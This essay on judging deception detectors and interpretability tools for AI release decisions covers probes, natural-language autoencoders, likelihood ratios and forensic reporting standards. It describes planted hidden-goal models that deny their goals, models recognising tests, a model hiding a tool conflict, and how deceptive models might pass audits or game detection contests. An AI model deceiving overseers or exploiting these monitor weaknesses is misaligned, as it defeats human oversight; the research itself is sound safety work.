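Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.0.

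Even a perfect score can mislead. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on a small model's true and false answers about history and then scored 1.000 on geography and science. But every prompt that called for a lie opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The probe could therefore have reached that score by detecting the game. *Rift* acknowledges this and recommends a stricter test that trains the probe on one form of deception and tests it on another.

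Probes tend to do worse when the form of deception changes. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement also worked on the others, but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on examples designed to separate what is true from what the user expects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that a published probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly when the same model is in a conversation.

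According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe that is almost perfect on familiar data can do worse than chance on other data. On that other data, it tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies, so a low deception score would be slight evidence of deception.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude that deception is too varied for a single detector. Their best general-purpose probe raised the AUC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is inflated because they chose the best probe for each type after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that a similar gain is possible when the type is known in advance. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and build a probe for each, but a developer can do this only for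 the kinds it has thought of.

The coding probe's 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate likewise describe its performance only on the models that researchers had available. A new model has different activations, so researchers would normally have to refit the probe. Even if the refitted probe still ranks faulty code above sound code, its alarm threshold may be too high or too low. The AUC would not reveal this because it does not depend on a threshold.

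A probe can also detect information that the model represents but does not use. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. For example, the coding probe might fire because the model has detected a deliberate error in someone else's code. Steering could help by showing whether the direction the probe reads affects the code the model writes.

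### Structure in random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI, in which a method finds an explanation inside a network that has random weights and so has learned nothing.

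As early as 2018, researchers scrambled a classifier's weights and found that its saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that drove its decision, could still look convincing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a more recent test with BERT, an older language model. Researchers fitted probes to each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the probes at every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. They then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the real model did better than the random copies by a statistically significant amount. The words of a review already contain much of the answer, and presumably enough of that information remains after passing through random layers for a probe to find it.

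Other findings held up when compared with random layers. BERT's middle layers contained more grammatical information than random layers did, and the last layers of another small model contained more information about where places are. The comparison therefore separates what a network has learned from what was already in its input, which a comparison with guessing cannot do.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the real models on automatic measures of interpretability. A high score on these measures does not show that a feature plays any part in the model's computation.

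Developers could run such checks on large models without retraining them. If B is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as well as the real one, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this good if the real network were no different from the random ones) is:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or just under 5%, which a release document could report in a sentence.

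### Several explanations for the same behaviour

A finding can reflect something the network really learned and still have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to examine completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

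One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms and found that the same network implemented both perfectly, each in several places. They also found many parts of the network that could each reproduce its behaviour alone.

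Researchers cannot search a large model exhaustively, so when they find one explanation that passes their tests, they cannot assume it is the only one. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a safety test. It may refuse because the requests are harmful or because it has recognised the test. Both explanations fit the results, but they predict opposite behaviour after release.

To choose between two explanations of a finding, researchers need an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, such as suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. Even then, a null result can mislead, because large networks often contain backup pathways. A model may behave the same after researchers remove a component it had been using.

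Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the model. Such an explanation may be enough for a release decision, provided researchers test the predictions in conditions similar to those in which the model will be used.

### Reporting the most striking results

Researchers who test enough features will find some that look relevant by chance. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 100,000 features, and researchers look for those that become active when a model misbehaves, using a test that an irrelevant feature passes 5% of the time. About 5,000 irrelevant features will pass, and a few of them may have alarming labels.

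To judge a finding such as the active "strategic manipulation" feature in Claude Mythos Preview, a reader needs to know how many features the researchers examined and whether they chose this one before or after seeing which were active. Researchers can guard against chance findings by choosing features using one set of transcripts and testing them on another.

The rule for counting a positive result can also mislead. To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of them referred to a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of falsely referring to a test, this rule would count about 40% of unaware transcripts as aware (1 − 0.99^50).

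The real false-alarm rate seems to be much lower. The rule flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. But the result depends on how many positions the researchers read, a choice they call arbitrary. They warn that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The contrast between 26% on coding problems and under 1% in ordinary use is therefore more informative than the 26% alone.

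The rule also misses cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected the situation was a test. The NLA measure showed less awareness than the model's own text, partly because the 50 positions rarely fell on the relevant passage. Even descriptions taken right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

### Faults that researchers plant themselves

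Detection rates usually come from model organisms, because researchers need to know which models have the fault. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

For example, the misaligned Haiku model had read documents that named its fault and described it in plain English. When an NLA produced phrases such as "known reward model biases", it was recovering a concept that the model had learned in words. A model that developed a fault during ordinary training might have no such concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern about backdoors, which are planted behaviours set off by a secret trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

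A model's secret is even easier to identify when it is a single word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of models with a secret word to those of the original models and recovered the word in most cases. This is useful evidence that NLAs can describe what further training has changed, but much weaker evidence that they can describe a diffuse tendency, such as slipping occasional errors into code.

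Deception research often uses a normal model instructed to lie as an easier substitute for a model that deceives without being told to. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance. A probe built this way may detect obedience to the instruction, which would be absent from a model that deceived without one.

Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting faults that nobody planted, as Bazzani and Mossing did with fabrication. But they still have to recognise each fault by some other means before testing a detector on it, so the collection will contain few of the faults that are hardest to notice. The coding probe's 80% detection rate was measured on models that researchers had made faulty, so it is probably optimistic for faults that arise by themselves.

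### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that neither interpretability nor any other current approach will reliably show that a very advanced AI is not deceiving people. He had once believed interpretability could. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can fake its outputs much more easily than its internal processes. Nanda replied that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which also has serious flaws.

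Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, special-purpose rules that no one has explained. A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them. Nanda's central point is that researchers may be able to show that a model is deceptive, but if they find no sign of deception, they cannot tell how much they have overlooked.

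One reader objected that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another answered that existing explanations address small parts of a model and capture perhaps 20–50% of those parts. A third pointed to a deception probe from Apollo Research with a reported accuracy of 95–99%. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from a new generation of models.

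Nanda does not think researchers should give up on these methods. He told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique that actually work". He wants developers to combine several imperfect methods whose errors differ. He was unsure how far his pessimism would hold once large numbers of AI systems were doing the research.

The best results with NLAs are compatible with his argument. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Nobody had planted this fault, and the researchers could inspect the faulty data directly, so the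 discovery did not depend on trusting the NLA.

Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a code execution tool that they had rigged to return the wrong answer, 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it saw the tool's output. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, supported this interpretation.

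In both cases, researchers had already seen the behaviour, used an NLA to form a hypothesis about it and confirmed the hypothesis in another way. It is harder to tell an executive whether a model has a fault that nobody has seen. If the coding probe flags nothing, the executive has no suspicious transcript to investigate or training example to look up, and has to rely on the probe's error rates, which may not hold for the new model.

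## Calculating how much a finding should change a belief

An executive who knows a probe's error rates can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much its result should change the estimated chance of a fault. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability.

Write P(fault) for the probability that a model has the fault, and P(E | fault) for the probability of a finding E if it does. The probability that a model both has the fault and produces the finding equals either side of this equation:

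P(fault | E) × P(E) = P(E | fault) × P(fault)

A matching equation holds for sound models. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), which is hard to estimate, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(fault | E) / P(sound | E) = [P(E | fault) / P(E | sound)] × [P(fault) / P(sound)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of a fault after the finding, and the last term is the prior odds, the odds before it. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is from a faulty model than from a sound one. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of a fault, one below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

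A detector that can only fire or stay silent has two likelihood ratios. Both come from its detection rate d and its false-alarm rate f:

Ratio for a hit = d / f

Ratio for silence = (1 − d) / (1 − f)

For the original coding probe, the ratio is 16 for a hit and 0.21 for no hit. The 0.21 is the reciprocal of the earlier 4.75, because the ratio now compares faulty models with sound ones.

### A better probe and a rarer fault

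Suppose researchers improve the coding probe until it detects 90% of faulty models and fires on only 1% of sound ones. Suppose also that the fault is rare, so assessors put the prior odds at 1 to 1,000. The likelihood ratio is now 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 when the probe fires, and 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.10, when it doesn't.

It may help to imagine 100,100 models, of which 100 have the fault:

| | Faulty models | Sound models | Share that are faulty |
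|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fires | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Probe stays silent | 10 | 99,000 | 0.01% |

A hit raises the probability of the fault from 0.1% to about 8%. The result is this low because sound models are so much more common than faulty ones that they produce most of the hits. Someone who hears "90% detection, 1% false alarms" may expect a much higher figure. The absence of a hit lowers the probability from 0.1% to about 0.01%. If the assessors had started from even odds, a hit would have raised the probability to 99%, and the absence of one would have lowered it to 9%.

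The two error rates matter for different results. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would double the ratio for a hit to 180 but leave the ratio for silence at 0.10. A developer who reports a null finding therefore needs to publish the detection rate above all, because a low false-alarm rate does not make silence stronger evidence.

A probe that raises many false alarms can still be useful when it raises no alarm. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes that detect mistakes in a model's calls to software tools. At a threshold that caught 90% of the mistakes, the probes on 70-billion-parameter models raised false alarms about 34% of the time on average. The ratio is only 2.6 for an alarm, but it is 0.15 for no alarm, which is not far from that of the much better imaginary probe.

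The AI agents that investigated the misaligned Haiku model with an NLA detected its hidden motive only 12–15% of the time, so a failed investigation would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Even if the agents never reported a hidden motive in a model that lacked one, the likelihood ratio for a failed investigation would be 0.85–0.88. Assessors who began by putting the probability of a hidden motive at 10% would lower it only to about 9%.

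### Allowing for a probe that does not work

These figures assume that the probe works as well on the new model as it did on the test models. Probes often do worse on unfamiliar data, so suppose there is a 20% chance that this one has failed completely and fires 1% of the time whether or not the fault is present.

A faulty model now produces silence with probability 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.278. A sound model still produces it with probability 0.99. The ratio for silence is therefore 0.278 / 0.99, or about 0.28. The same method gives the other entries in this table:

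| Assumption about the probe | Ratio for a hit | Ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|
| It works as tested | 90 | 0.10 |
| 20% chance of failure; a failed probe fires 1% of the time | 72 | 0.28 |
| 20% chance of failure; a failed probe fires 10% of the time | 26 | 0.27 |

In the second row, silence loses much more of its value than a hit does, because a dead probe is nearly always silent and a hit is therefore some evidence that the probe is working. A hit is weaker evidence of that in the third row, where a failed probe produces most of the false alarms. A probe could fail this way if its threshold is too low for the new model's activations.

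When a failed probe fires at the same rate as a working probe does on sound models, the ratio for silence has a simple form:

Ratio for silence = 0.8 × (0.10 / 0.99) + 0.2

A more sensitive probe would shrink the first term but not the 0.2, so even a probe that never missed a fault when working would have a ratio of 0.2. If the probe has a one-in-five chance of failing, its silence can therefore cut the odds of a fault by at most a factor of five.

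Repeated runs of one probe, like repeated investigations with one NLA, can all miss the same fault. Suppose the researchers run the probe on several separate sets of prompts, and a working probe has an independent 90% chance of detecting the fault on each set. If the probe doesn't work, it fails on every set.

| Silent runs | Ratio if the probe certainly works | Ratio with a 20% chance of failure |
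|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.20 |

A developer who ignored the possibility of failure would overstate the evidence about 200-fold after three silent runs. Hundreds more silent runs would increase this error, but the correct ratio would not fall below 0.20.

The researchers would do better to check whether the probe works on this model by training a copy to have the fault and running the probe on it. If the probe fired, the odds that it works would rise from 4:1 to 360:1, and the likelihood ratio for its not firing on the original model would return to about 0.10. This assumes that a planted fault is similar enough to a natural one for the test to be fair. They could also use a second method that fails for different reasons. Two methods with the same error rates and independent 20% chances of failure would have a combined ratio of about 0.08 if neither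 fired.

The 20% is a judgement. Developers could base it on evidence instead by recording how often their probes stayed accurate when applied to a new generation of models.

### How strong a ratio test data can support

Suppose researchers run the probe on 300 sound models and it never fires. Dividing the detection rate by zero would give an infinite ratio for a hit, but a probe with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would also get through 300 trials without a false alarm about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The usual 95% upper limit on the rate solves this equation:

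(1 − f)^300 = 0.05

If a test gives no false positives in 300 trials where the property is absent, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is just under 1%. With a detection rate of 90%, the data therefore support a likelihood ratio of about 90. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n trials with no errors is 3 / n, so the researchers would need about 3,000 such trials with no false positives to support a ratio of 900.

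The same limit applies to missed faults, where test sets are usually much smaller. If a probe catches all ten model organisms that researchers have built, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, so the data can't support a silence ratio much stronger than 0.26.

When a claim is about models, researchers also have to count the models tested rather than the prompts. Giving 300 prompts to three sound models is closer to running three trials than 300. If a test raises no false alarms on 20 sound models, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is still 14%, which supports a likelihood ratio of only about 6 for a hit.

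Small samples can make a false-alarm rate unreliable. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested probes as monitors for instructions that would lead a robot to do harm. The researchers set each threshold to allow 1% false alarms, but they had only 40 to 47 harmless examples per threshold, so in effect they put it just above the highest harmless score. Such a threshold could easily have a true false-alarm rate of 6–7%. In one case, the probe flagged 6 of 10 harmless instructions for an unseen task. The paper describes its monitoring rates as indicative only.

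*Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) is a better model for reporting, although its subject is different. The researchers wanted to show that their detector falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary DNA sequences. Before generating the data, they recorded that they could allow at most eight false alarms. They then reported the upper limit on the false-alarm rate for each condition, the highest of which was 0.85%, and disclosed that a secondary check had narrowly missed the target at 1.015%.

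Test data matter just as much to a person who receives a ratio from a specialist. In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, Lund and Iyer (2022), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue that the expert's statement is itself evidence. They say recipients should ask how often the expert would make that statement if each proposition were true, instead of following the common advice to multiply their own prior odds by the expert's ratio.

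*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024) gives an example in which a fingerprint examiner tells an imaginary recipient, Alice, that a print is an "identification". Alice assumes that examiners have some skill but doesn't know how much, and her likelihood ratio is 4. She then learns that, in a large test, examiners reported an identification for 61.4% of pairs from the same finger and 0.147% of pairs from different fingers. Her ratio rises to 358. It stays below the observed ratio of about 418 because the test produced only six false identifications, too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If an examiner declares a ratio of one billion and offers no test results, Alice's own ratio is about 2.

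The exact numbers depend on the assumptions Lund and Iyer chose for Alice, but an executive is in much the same position. If a white-box team says its evidence is "very strong", the executive should trust that claim only as far as the team's track record justifies.

A record can show that a neutral-sounding result favours one proposition. In a study of cartridge cases that Lund and Iyer cite, firearms examiners answered "inconclusive" for 1% of pairs from the same gun and 33.7% of pairs from different guns. That answer was therefore about 33 times as likely when the guns were different. An "inconclusive" interpretability result might also favour one proposition, and a developer could find out by counting how often faulty and sound models produce it.

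### Published error rates for deception probes

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some real figures:

| Probe and test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio for a hit | Ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe, as published in 2025 | at least 96% | 1% | 96 | 0.04 |
| The same probe with a corrected threshold | 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 0.27 |
| A 2026 probe on a model denying its hidden goal | 94% | 2% | 47 | 0.06 |

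The correction comes from *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce Apollo's result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the described method uses the average score of each response. Correcting this lowered the ratio for a hit by about a quarter, but made the ratio for silence almost seven times weaker. A developer who relied on the published figure would have greatly overestimated how much a null finding should change their belief.

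The type of probe Apollo used had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.52 on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that the probe passes, so guessing scores 0.5. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, a score of 0.52 would mean a detection rate of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 0.96 when the probe doesn't flag an answer.

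The last row of the table comes from *Telling FIBS*, in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more complex probes on a much larger and more varied collection of deceptive and honest transcripts. Their probes worked well on most of the hidden-goal models they tried, including several from Cooney and colleagues. This is encouraging, though they set the 2% threshold on the same honest answers they used to measure the false-alarm rate.

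Readers cannot always divide a published detection rate by a published false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, then compared the agents' reports with their actions. A probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, 56.8% at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

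A reader can't calculate the correct ratio for a hit from the first of those figures without the number of honest runs that set off the probe, because the researchers measured detection per run but false alarms per turn. Ignoring this difference gives a ratio of about 19. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if every turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of honest runs would set off the probe at least once, and the ratio would be only 1.3. The ratio would be higher if the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs.

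Other studies leave out false alarms. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that one probe caught 99% of the lies in a game about the model's identity and none of the lies in which a model denied having hazardous knowledge. The study compared how models represent different lies and left strict false-alarm limits to later work. A probe that flagged every answer would catch 100% of the lies, so someone judging a release can't tell how much the 99% should change their belief without also knowing the false-alarm rate.

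### Scores, calibration and Cllr

Most probes produce a score. Researchers lose information when they reduce it to "fired" or "silent", because a score just above the threshold then counts the same as one far above it. They can instead calculate a ratio for the score itself by dividing how common it is among faulty models by how common it is among sound ones. If 12% of faulty models and 3% of sound models score between 0.6 and 0.7, a score in that range has a ratio of 4.

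A probe score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of deception. Suppose the probe is calibrated on a set of examples, so that 90% of those it scores at 0.9 are deceptive. If half the set is deceptive, a score of 0.9 raises the odds of deception from 1:1 to 9:1, multiplying them by 9. If only a tenth is deceptive, the same score raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, multiplying them by 81.

Reducing detailed evidence to one score can also distort its value. *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry, 2020) studied a simple case with a known likelihood ratio. The score measured only how much a crime-scene sample differed from a suspect's sample. It ignored how unusual the crime-scene sample was, and the resulting ratio could be wrong by an enormous factor or favour the wrong proposition. The worst errors were rare, and in the simulations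 the score-based ratio usually fell in the same broad range as the correct one and tended to understate the evidence.

Researchers need a way to check whether the ratios they report deserve belief. The AUC cannot do this, because it would stay the same if a specialist multiplied every ratio by a thousand. The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), a measure from research on automatic speaker recognition, penalises such exaggeration:

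Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over faulty models + average of log₂(1 + LR) over sound models]

LR is the ratio that the specialist reported for each model. A ratio far below 1 for a faulty model, or far above 1 for a sound one, raises Cllr substantially. Cllr is 0 for perfect evidence and 1 if the specialist reports a ratio of 1 for every model, which amounts to having no evidence.

Suppose the improved probe fires on 9 of 10 faulty test models and 1 of 100 sound ones. The specialist could attach different ratios to the same results:

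| Ratio reported for a hit | Ratio reported for silence | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9,000 | 0.001 | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.10 |

The first row uses the rates observed in the test and has the lowest log loss this probe could achieve on these data. In the second row, the specialist exaggerates the ratio, which doubles the loss. Most of the increase comes from the one faulty model that the probe missed. The loss for that model is log₂(10.9), or 3.4, with the observed ratio and about 10 with the exaggerated one. In the last row, decision-makers would have been better off without the probe, although it made the same two errors as in the other rows.

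A Cllr calculated from ten faulty models is uncertain, and it applies only to the kinds of model in the test. It would still be useful in a release document because it checks the specialist's stated likelihood ratios as well as the instrument.

### Choosing the two propositions

A likelihood ratio compares two propositions, and changing either can change the ratio. Suppose some sound models specialise in reviewing insecure code, and the improved probe fires on 45% of them because their activations contain information about errors that other people planted. A hit then favours "this model plants errors" over "this is an ordinary sound model" by 90 to 1, but over "this is a sound reviewing model" by only 2 to 1.

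If 5% of sound models are reviewers, the false-alarm rate across all sound models is 3.2% and the ratio is 28. Someone who knows nothing else about the new model should use 28, but should use 2 if they know it is a reviewer.

The "fabrication awareness" pattern in the Mythos 5.1 card has the same problem. If the NLA's text describes a result as invented about as often when the claim was careless as when it was knowingly invented, the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is close to 1, no matter how well the text separates inventions from honest reports.

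*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why this is a serious problem for research on strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers rarely have examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception. In one common test, the model plays a secret agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction.

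A detection rate measured on role-play examples is the probability of a hit given role-play. It can stand in for the probability of a hit given strategic deception only if the probe responds similarly to both. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but point out that nobody can check this without confirmed examples of strategic deception.

Many researchers therefore study a simpler proposition, that the model said something it believed to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this explicitly and make no claim about intent. This proposition is easier to test, but researchers still have to establish what the model believed. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. The instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was not a lie.

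### From a deceptive transcript to a deceptive model

A release decision is about what a model is disposed to do, but researchers usually run a probe on one transcript at a time. The model may have a bad disposition that is inactive in the transcripts they examine.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that behaved differently depending on who its instructions said the user was. With enterprise customers, it steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied having any such goal. With free-tier users, it behaved normally. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers and flagged 2% of the denials to free-tier users.

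The ratio for a hit is therefore 47 in one setting and 1 in the other, for the same model. The probe may still have been correct on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal, so its denial would not be a lie. But an executive who asked whether the model had a hidden goal would have been falsely reassured.

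In a real audit, nobody knows which setting activates the behaviour. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the auditors happen to use the right one. The probe's detection rate for the disposition is then 0.25 × 0.94 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio for a null finding rises from 0.06 to 0.77, so a null finding that looked strong provides very little reassurance. Auditors can improve this by testing a wider range of settings, which raises the 25% chance, but a better probe would hardly help.

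It is also hard to infer a deceptive disposition from a deceptive transcript. Zhang and colleagues tested nine current models under pressures such as an order that conflicted with the user's request. The share of runs with a misleading report ranged from none of the 472 judged for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when a probe correctly identifies a misleading report, that one report does little to distinguish a model with a dangerous hidden aim from an ordinary model that sometimes claims success after failing. Showing that a model has a hidden aim requires different evidence, such as misleading reports that consistently serve the same goal.

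### When a deceptive model could have produced the same report

In 2025, the blogger nostalgebraist made a related criticism of Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, which reported many tests of whether Claude Opus 4 was deceptive or had hidden goals. Nostalgebraist asked whether a deceptive model that knew it was being tested would have led to much the same observations.

This is a claim that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose a sound model would receive such a report 95% of the time and a deceptive one 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.95, which lowers a 10% prior probability of deception only to 9.5%. A longer card would not change this result, because a hundred tests that a deceptive model would pass provide no more evidence of soundness than one such test.

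Nostalgebraist also worried that the developer might keep adjusting a model until it passed the tests. Every model it released would then have passed, whether the model was sound or had merely learned to handle those particular tests. People who wrote the card replied that they had not done this for the alignment assessment, but agreed that repeatedly adjusting a model until their best testers stopped finding problems would raise many of the same concerns.

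Their other replies are arguments that the ratio is well below 1. One author thought a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in development, and the team had tested early snapshots as well as the final version. Another thought Opus 4 could not fake good behaviour without revealing this in its written reasoning a noticeable fraction of the time. If either is right, a deceptive Opus 4 would often have received a worse report.

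These arguments are sensible, but they came without an estimate of how often a deceptive model would have been caught. The second also weakens as models become more capable, and its author accepted that the methods would not be enough for a future model that could hide its abilities or aims. The authors stressed that they had not written the assessment as a safety case. Nostalgebraist did not think Opus 4 was a deceptive schemer, but objected that the card provided little of the reason for believing it wasn't.

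The most direct answer would be to measure the missing probability. Researchers could build deceptive models that try to pass the assessment, mix them with sound ones and give them to auditors who do not know which is which. If nine of ten deceptive models received a clean report, nostalgebraist would be largely right. If only two did, and 95% of sound models also received one, the ratio for a clean report would be about 0.21, with a wide margin of error because only ten deceptive models were tested. The developer could also keep some tests out of development and run them once at the end, but these tests would lose some of their value once the developer used a failure to repair the model.

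White-box evidence could make a large difference here if activations are harder to fake than answers. Researchers could check this by including probes and NLAs in the blind test. Cooney and colleagues propose a contest of this kind for lie detectors, in which one team builds models that lie and another tries to catch them. They want it to support statements such as "there is less than a 5% probability" that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control, but they do not think current methods can do so with high confidence. A capable model might also recognise the contest and make its lies easier to detect there than in use, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

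## Likelihood ratios and verbal scales in forensic science

Courts have long depended on specialists whose results they cannot check. A laboratory may find that glass on a suspect's jacket resembles glass from a broken window, and the jury must then decide how much the resemblance matters. In such cases, many forensic scientists now report a likelihood ratio or a standard phrase that stands for a range of ratios.

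The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommended this approach for every forensic discipline in a 2015 guideline. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), ENFSI wants nearly sixty laboratories to adopt it. The Dutch institute had used it in all its work since 2010.

### What the expert reports and what the court decides

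Under the guideline, the expert considers how probable the findings are given each of two competing propositions, usually the prosecution's account and the defence's. The court supplies the prior odds, which depend on witnesses, alibis and other evidence, and reaches a verdict. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* explains that prior odds come from information outside the expert's evidence, so an expert who estimated them would be going beyond their expertise. Estimating posterior odds would also go beyond it, because they can't be calculated without prior odds.

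An examiner who testifies that a shoe "probably" made a mark has therefore done part of the court's job, using undisclosed prior odds. Testifying that the shoe "could have made the mark" avoids that mistake but gives the court almost no information, because it is true whether one shoe in two would match or one in a million. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science, A Primer*, list this wording among those that lawyers may meet for a footwear comparison, and warn that ambiguous conclusions have contributed to miscarriages of justice.

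ENFSI also asks experts to write down, before they examine anything, what they might find and how probable each result would be under each proposition. In one of its examples, the police allege that a suspect kicked in a double-glazed window. The examiner expects to find many fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes, but finds only two, both matching the same pane. Switching to the question of whether those two fragments came from that pane would be misleading, because it would leave out the missing glass, which is evidence against the allegation. Interpretability researchers would make the same mistake if they expected a hidden goal to show up in many transcripts, found one suggestive activation, and reported only how well that activation matched the goal.

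The propositions must also address the issue the court has to settle. Suppose a suspect has an alleged victim's DNA on his hands and says it got there through ordinary social contact. The ratio for "this is her DNA" might be in the billions, but nobody disputes whose DNA it is. ENFSI warns that a court could mistake this ratio for extremely strong support for the claim of assault. A high ratio for "this transcript contains a lie" could similarly mislead an executive who needs to know whether the model has a hidden aim.

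### The prosecutor's fallacy

People commit the prosecutor's fallacy when they mistake the probability of the evidence if a person is innocent for the probability that the person is innocent given the evidence. They make the same mistake with likelihood ratios when they treat the ratio as the posterior odds, which is correct only if the prior odds are 1 to 1.

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) works through an altered version of a real murder case. A pull tab was missing from a zipper on the victim's jacket, and the police found a matching tab in the defendant's backyard. A witness said that 5 million zippers of this type had been ordered for the state. Cuellar guesses that the state also had 500 million tabs of other types. The tab was certain to match if it came from the jacket, but if it came from elsewhere, the chance of a match was 5 million in 505 million,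 or about 1%.

Likelihood ratio = 1 / (5,000,000 / 505,000,000) = 101

Prior odds = 1 to 505,000,000

Posterior odds = 101 × (1 / 505,000,000) = 1 to 5,000,000

A prosecutor who treated the likelihood ratio of 101 as odds would claim a 99% probability that the tab came from the victim's jacket, even though 5 million other tabs would have matched just as well. The guess of 500 million affects both the ratio and the prior odds but cancels out when they are multiplied. The prior odds are also based on the assumption that every tab in the state was equally likely to end up in that backyard, and other evidence against the defendant could change them greatly.

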